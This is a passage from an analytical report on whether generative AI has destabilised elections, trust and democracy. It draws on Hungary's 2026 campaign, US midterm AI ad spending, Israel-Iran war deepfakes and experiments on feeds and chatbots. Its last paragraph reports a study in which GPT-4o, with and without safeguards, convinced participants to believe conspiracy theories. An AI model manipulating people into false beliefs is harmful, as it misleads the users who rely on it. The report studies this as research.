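Fidesz, the party of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, used AI content in its campaign to a degree that no other EU country had experienced, according to Krekó and colleagues. The party had previously relied on heavy paid advertising on social media. Once political advertisements were banned, it flooded the platforms with ordinary posts and relaunched advertisements as soon as the platforms took them down. AI-generated videos showed the horrors of war or portrayed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine's president and the head of the European Commission. Pro-government media circulated an AI-written "programme" for Magyar's party, Tisza, which included extra taxes on pets. A court ruled against these claims, but a printed newspaper repeating them still went to every household.

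The Political Capital Institute surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone in late March, and 73 per cent said they had come across AI-generated content on social media. Of those who had seen deepfake videos, 52 per cent had been unsure whether one was real. Some 37 per cent said that manipulated content had fooled them at some point, a figure that leaves out anyone who was fooled and never found out.

Fidesz lost. Krekó and colleagues conclude that the AI campaign only partly succeeded in swaying opinion, for several reasons. Ninety per cent of Hungarians called such tools entirely unacceptable in politics. Voters trusted Magyar more than Orbán, and he could contest false stories directly. He also talked about health care, education and corruption while the government talked about Ukraine. Independent online media had built a large audience, and advance warnings had prepared people for manipulation.

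These explanations are reasonable, but the survey cannot show which matter most, because it recorded what people had seen and what they thought of it, not whether it changed their vote. The disapproval figure is especially weak evidence, since voters routinely say they dislike negative campaigning and parties still pay for it. The case shows that a governing party with ample resources could saturate a country of under ten million people with synthetic media and still be voted out. It is also a hard test of the demand argument, because Fidesz had every advantage in distribution and the argument is weakest where one side dominates the media.

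### The US midterms, November 2026

American campaigns mostly avoided AI-generated advertisements in 2024 because they feared how the press and public would react, according to research cited by PolitiFact. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on such advertisements in that year's campaigns. By 2026 that restraint had gone. In May 2026, Wesleyan Media Project (2026) counted 33 AI advertisements worth $19.7 million. The count reached 164 by 4 September, worth just under $80 million, according to *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), and 220 by 11 October, worth more than $137 million. After the election, Deck (2026) reported a final figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter.

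These sums need a total to stand against, and it should be from the same date, because spending accelerates sharply towards an election.

| Point in the campaign | Known AI advertisements | All political advertising | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | $19.7 million | Just under $2 billion | About 1% |
| 4 September | Just under $80 million | $2.98 billion by 9 August | Below 2.7% |
| 11 October | Over $137 million | Over $7 billion by 25 October | About 2% |
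| Whole campaign | $187 million | $12.06 billion | About 1.6% |

The share was around 1 or 2 per cent throughout, but only the May figures match in both date and scope. The September share is too high because its total, from Wesleyan Media Project (2026), is almost four weeks older than the AI count. The October share is slightly too low because its total, from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), is two weeks newer. The final total, which Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026) quotes from CNBC, covers more kinds of political advertising than Wesleyan's totals.

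These figures are all minimums, because the researchers found AI advertisements through disclaimers, news reports and their own viewing, and no federal law requires a disclaimer. These methods catch a deepfake of Barack Obama patting a candidate on the back but miss an AI-generated handshake that replaces stock footage. The undercount matters less for claim 4 than it seems to, since the undetected uses are mostly harmless.

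The counts also exaggerate the growth somewhat. In May the project's staff had only just begun checking advertisements themselves, so part of the later increase reflects better searching. Searchers find labelled advertisements first, so better searching would also help explain why the proportion carrying a disclaimer fell from 48 per cent in May to 27 per cent in October (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

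Republican sponsors paid for 81 per cent of the advertisements in the October count, and one of their main targets was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading his old social media posts aloud. PolitiFact found that the posts were real but the footage was fake. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, later ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue about God and gender. The second advertisement is much more deceptive because it gives viewers false information about what Talarico said.

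Talarico won. NPR's post-election report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements. They had little success to point to after heavy losses at every level.

Chatbots could also have misinformed voters without any campaign's involvement, but only 8 per cent of American adults used one for information about the election, according to Pew Research Center data that Bode and Groome report. An audit they describe found that chatbots correctly answered about 92 to 95 per cent of questions on when, where and how to vote.

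### What a targeted candidate's win can show

Talarico's win rules out an effect large enough to beat him, but it does not show that the deepfakes had no effect, because nobody knows how he would have done without them. They may have reduced his margin, or increased it by disgusting people or bringing him attention. Attackers also spend most against candidates who look likely to win, so a list of heavily deepfaked candidates will contain many winners even if every deepfake reduces its target's vote.

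The effect of the deepfakes in Texas can't be isolated because too much else was going on. Talarico's campaign spent $18.1 million on advertising between mid-June and 9 August, while Paxton's spent $90,000, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Outside groups then spent heavily, and by early October only 27 per cent of the advertising money in the race favoured Talarico, according to the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Republicans also had a bad year across the country.

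An experiment could separate these causes. Advertisers on internet-connected television can choose which households see an advertisement, so a campaign or a platform could randomly assign households to see the deepfake, the same attack made with ordinary footage and a narrator, or an unrelated advertisement. After the election, researchers would ask people in all three groups how they had voted. Comparing the deepfake group with the group that saw the unrelated advertisement would give the total effect of the attack. Claim 4 depends on how much AI adds to that effect, which researchers would measure by comparing the deepfake group with the group that saw the ordinary attack.

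Such an experiment would have to be very large. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, who ran 59 experiments with political advertisements for *The small effects of political advertising* (2020), found that one advertisement moved vote choice by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, researchers need about

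*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people in each, where *p* is the share who support the candidate. With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.007, *n* is 80,000. Asking people beforehand how they mean to vote would reduce that a great deal, perhaps to 16,000 if their earlier answers explained four-fifths of the variation. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has no chance of finding such an effect. The absence of measured harm from AI advertisements is therefore compatible with a shift of half a point, which could decide a close race, but not with the upheaval that the Council had in mind.

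### AI video in the Israel-Iran war

Wars and emergencies are a better test of claim 4 than elections. People want news urgently, reliable footage is scarce, and many have not yet formed a view of what happened, so the demand argument is weaker. When Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, AI video spread on a scale fact-checkers had not seen in any earlier conflict. Matt Murphy, Olga Robinson and Shayan Sardarizadeh, of the BBC's verification team, examined dozens of posts for *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* (2025). Many were AI-generated clips that exaggerated Iran's military power or showed invented damage in Israel. The three most viewed fake videos together had more than 100 million views. One pro-Iranian account that posted such material doubled its following to 1.4 million in under a week.

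Even in the conflict between Israel and Iran, some of the misleading footage was not made with AI. A clip that supposedly showed Iran shooting down an Israeli F-35 reached 21 million views on TikTok, but it came from a flight simulator game. Pro-Israel accounts reposted old footage of protests in Iran as if it were new.

The documented consequences were mostly confusion and profit. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, gave contradictory answers when users asked whether a video of a ruined airport was genuine. The BBC team reported no riot, panic or military decision resulting from the fakes. A hundred million views is a large number, but it includes repeat and accidental views, and many of the viewers were far from the fighting and had no decision to make.

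The clearest recent case of a falsehood causing unrest did not depend on AI video. After a 17-year-old boy murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, online posts falsely identified him as an asylum seeker with a Muslim-sounding name. Riots followed in towns across the country, and crowds attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. Some people made AI images to stir up the anger, but the original rumour was text, much like the messages that had led to lynchings in India before 2021.

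All the fakes in these elections and crises were also recordings or still images. The Council wrote about *real-time* synthetic media, which would let an impostor appear live as a general or minister and answer questions, so none of these cases tested that possibility.

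## Checking the claims about trust, information silos and democracy

No fake has demonstrably destabilised a country in the past few years, but claims 5 to 7 describe slower damage: falling trust, a retreat into information silos and the erosion of democracy. Judging them requires evidence that each trend continued after 2021 and that AI contributed to it. Evidence of AI's contribution is much harder to find, because any trend already under way when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 must have begun for other reasons.

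### The Council's figures, brought up to date

| Measure | Position around 2021 | Latest | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in trust in institutions | 16 points (informed against mass public) | 15 points (high against low incomes, 2026) | No, different groups |
| People who trust most news most of the time | 44% (2021) | 37% (2026) | Largely, though the survey has added countries |
| People living where democracy is declining | 34% (2020) | 41% (2025) | Roughly, new method since 2024 |
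| People living where democracy is improving | 4% (2020) | 5% (2025) | Roughly, new method since 2024 |
| Consecutive years of decline in freedom | 15 (2020) | 20 (2025) | Yes |

The National Intelligence Council's figure for the trust gap and Edelman's 2026 figure compare different groups, so their similarity doesn't show that the gap has held steady. The Council used Edelman's comparison of the "informed public", meaning well-off graduates who follow the news closely, with everyone else. Edelman (2026) compares the highest-earning quarter of people with the lowest-earning quarter. That gap was 6 points in 2012, 16 in 2022 and 15 in 2026, so it stopped growing just as generative AI began to spread.

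The gap in trust between people on high and low incomes widened because trust rose faster among those on high incomes. Their average trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations rose from 49 per cent in 2012 to 63 per cent in 2026, while the average among people on low incomes rose from 43 to 48 per cent. In the latest year, Edelman's average for 28 countries rose from 56 to 57. Trust rose by 8 points in the United Arab Emirates, 7 in Nigeria and 5 each in Brazil, Australia and South Korea, but fell by 6 in France.

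The evidence on trust in news fits claim 5 better. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports the lowest level of trust since the institute began asking about it in 2015, with falls in 29 of 48 markets. The steepest falls were in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, according to the University of Oxford. Trust held up in the Nordic countries and Germany, as the European Federation of Journalists notes in *2026 Digital News Report* (2026).

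The timing makes it hard to blame AI. In earlier editions, the global figure fell from 44 per cent in 2021 to 40 per cent in 2023, then stayed there for two more years while chatbots and image generators were spreading fast. The Reuters Institute attributes part of the 2026 drop to a wider loss of faith in institutions and to politicians' attacks on journalists. Another part comes from a change in what people consume. Someone can trust newspapers and TikTok as much as before and still report less trust in "news" because they now get more of it through TikTok. The institute also found that the most popular news outlets have kept people's trust better than news in general has.

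Some people attribute changes in their trust to AI. When Edelman (2026) asked what had affected their trust over the past five years, 37 per cent named generative AI, the same share as named trade wars. Inflation came first at 54 per cent and misinformation second at 50. These answers are people's own explanations, and the question covered gains in trust as well as losses. Fear of falsehoods has risen more clearly than trust has fallen. In the same survey, 65 per cent worry that other countries plant falsehoods in their media to inflame divisions, up 11 points since 2021.

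### Democracy declined, mostly for older reasons

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a record 41 per cent of people live in declining democracies and hardening autocracies. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), the project behind the figure, used to compare each country's score with its score ten years earlier. It now looks for runs of small annual falls that add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this stricter method, the number of countries in decline fell from 50 in 2021 to 44 in 2025. Some countries, such as Russia, left the list because they had become stable autocracies.

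The share of people rose while the number of countries fell because large countries dominate that share. The United States, which joined the list with the 2025 data, adds about 4 percentage points. India accounts for about 18 of the 41 points, and its decline began long before generative AI. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), updated in 2026, dates India's entry to 2008. It also notes that one rival index still counts India as a democracy, although every other measure it examined shows some decline there.

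Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) counts 54 countries where rights deteriorated that year and 35 where they improved. The erosion in claim 7 has therefore continued, as the Council expected. But generative AI arrived late in the decline, since 17 of the 20 years had passed by the end of 2022.

These organisations attribute the decline of democracy mostly to the acts of governments and armies. Freedom House lists coups, armed conflicts, attacks on institutions by elected leaders, and repression. Nord and colleagues find that, of the 44 countries where democracy is declining, 32 have governments that censor the media and 30 have governments that repress civil society. In the United States, they find the largest loss in Congress's ability to restrain the president, while elections are largely unaffected so far. Disinformation may still have helped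 some of these leaders win office, but none of the elections examined earlier is a clear case of AI doing so. Censorship also aids disinformation, because it leaves citizens with fewer ways to check a rumour.

### Doubt about real evidence

Experiments can test whether fakes reduce trust, which national trends cannot show. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick ran an early one for *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showing 2,005 British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw the full video, which reveals the trick at the end, and others saw a short clip without the ending. Only about one in six participants believed that Obama had said it, but over a third of those who saw a clip were unsure, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, though this is a correlation, because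 the researchers could randomise which video people saw but not whether they were unsure.

For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented Americans with made-up scandals about a politician. Nearly half believed the deepfake video, but audio and text versions of the same story were just as convincing. When participants had to sort real videos from fake ones, party loyalty made them too ready to call real footage fake when that suited their side, but it did not distort their judgment of the deepfakes.

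Warnings can make this worse. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) that general warnings led people to disbelieve genuine political videos without making them better at spotting fakes. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested warnings about specific videos in the experiments for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). They found that people who had been told a video was fake still let its content influence their judgment of the person shown.

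When people doubt genuine footage, politicians can gain an advantage by dismissing real evidence as fake, which is called the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants learned of a real political scandal, then read a response from the politician. In some versions the politician said nobody could know what was true any more, and in others that opponents had invented the story to do damage. Both lies won back some support, including among people from the other party, and both worked better than apologising or staying silent.

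The lies worked when participants had read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen it on video. They also did not reduce general trust in the media, which counts directly against the mechanism in claim 5. The video result may be out of date. The lies failed against video because people thought it was hard to fake, and Schiff and colleagues collected their data before anyone with a phone could generate convincing footage. Repeating the experiment now would be among the most useful tests of claim 5.

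### Like-minded feeds and hostile feelings

The National Intelligence Council reasoned in claim 6 that social media would create echo chambers, which would then polarise people's perceptions of policies, institutions and events. Researchers measure exposure and polarisation separately. They can measure exposure by, for example, the share of posts in a person's feed that come from people with the same politics. To measure polarisation, they commonly ask people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtract the rating for the other party from the rating for their own. Someone whose feed is full of family photographs from like-minded friends can have very one-sided exposure and feel no hostility to anyone. People who see their opponents every day may still be hostile to them if they see only their most insulting posts.

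Brendan Nyhan and colleagues measured both on Facebook around the 2020 US election, with the cooperation of its owner, Meta. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that a typical user got just over half of their content from like-minded sources and only about 15 per cent from sources on the other side. Echo chambers existed, but they were only partial. The researchers then reduced like-minded content by about a third for three months in the feeds of a randomly chosen group among some 23,000 users. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. In a companion study by Andrew Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram users who saw posts in chronological order instead of an order chosen by an algorithm did not become less polarised either.

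These results do not show that the platforms are harmless. They cover only three months, which is short compared with years of use. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison probably contained less of it than usual.

Two later experiments on X did find effects. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that turning the algorithm on moved users' views on several issues in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. This may explain the weak results at Meta, where researchers switched off an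 algorithm that had already shaped people's networks for years. Neither change on X had a significant effect on hostility between the parties.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed the tone of the feed instead. About 1,250 volunteers installed a browser extension during the 2024 campaign. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed contempt for opponents or for democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 degrees colder. The change is small, but comparable to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. The platforms can therefore affect both opinions and hostility, as the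 Council feared, but what the algorithm promotes seems to matter more than isolation from other views.

It is less clear whether silos have grown since 2021. Edelman found that only 39 per cent of people get information at least weekly from sources with different politics from their own, down 6 points in a year. The share fell significantly in 20 of 28 countries. DiResta (2026), in *Crisis of Trust 2026*, interprets this as the marketplace of ideas emptying out. But many people are abandoning news of every kind. The Reuters Institute reports that the share who are very interested in news has fallen by an average of 13 points since 2021, and people who read less news will come across fewer opposing sources even if they have not joined a silo.

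Other figures from the same survey are mixed. The share of people who get news only from social media and video platforms doubled between 2020 and 2026, to 12 per cent. Yet those who follow individual news creators also use more traditional media than average, and people who prefer impartial news outnumber those who want news that matches their views by more than two to one. A small group can also be in a much worse position than the average suggests. On Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news, according to a study cited by Brookings.

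### Chatbots as gatekeepers

The Council expected news outlets, platforms and trusted authorities to act as gatekeepers who would sort truth from fiction. It came closest to foreseeing chatbots when it wrote that algorithms would produce content that "could overtake expertise" (page 74), but it did not describe people asking a machine directly about the news.

So far chatbots are a minor gatekeeper. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and 1 per cent call them their main source. Use did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. In the US midterms, 8 per cent of adults used chatbots for election information. The heaviest users are people who already follow the news closely, so for now chatbots mostly add to other sources.

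About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, which is the job that the Council described. This use ranks high in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in some with low trust in news, such as Hungary and Romania. Only 20 per cent of the public trusts news from chatbots, compared with 44 per cent of users. A little under half of users say that they always or often click through to the original reporting, though people tend to overstate such habits in surveys.

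How well chatbots do this job depends on what people ask. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested them on election falsehoods for *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* (2026). The chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most failed to recognise AI-made media. This is probably because journalists and courts have refuted the well-known theories in text that the models can draw on, while no such text exists for a new image. Chatbots are therefore least reliable on new fakes, which are what voters would most need help checking.

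AI is not the only source of confusion about elections. In Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden, one of the Brennan Center's authors, says that false theories have gained ground as traditional gatekeepers have lost influence, and that the president and his administration repeat many of them. This only partly fits the Council's account. People may depend on favourite authorities, as the Council forecast, but those authorities may be misleading them.

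### Changing beliefs tied to identity

The last part of claim 6 is that flagging or removing falsehoods would seldom change beliefs tied to a person's identity. An older experiment supports a narrow version of this. For *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan and other colleagues gave Americans fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not change.

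Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand then tested conversation instead of labels. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief fell even among people who said the theory was important to their worldview.

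This is strong evidence that facts can persuade such people. It does not refute the Council's sentence, which was about flags and removals. A flag states a verdict and a removal gives no reasons, whereas the model gave detailed counterarguments for as long as the person stayed in the conversation. The participants were also paid volunteers, as in the persuasion experiments, and committed believers may never start such a conversation on their own.

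The same tool can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk to GPT-4o about conspiracy theories they were unsure of. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly as well. Participants liked the model that promoted the theories better than the one that debunked them. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, and an instruction to use only accurate information made the model much worse at spreading false beliefs. That instruction is easy to add, but the chatbot's operator decides whether to use it.
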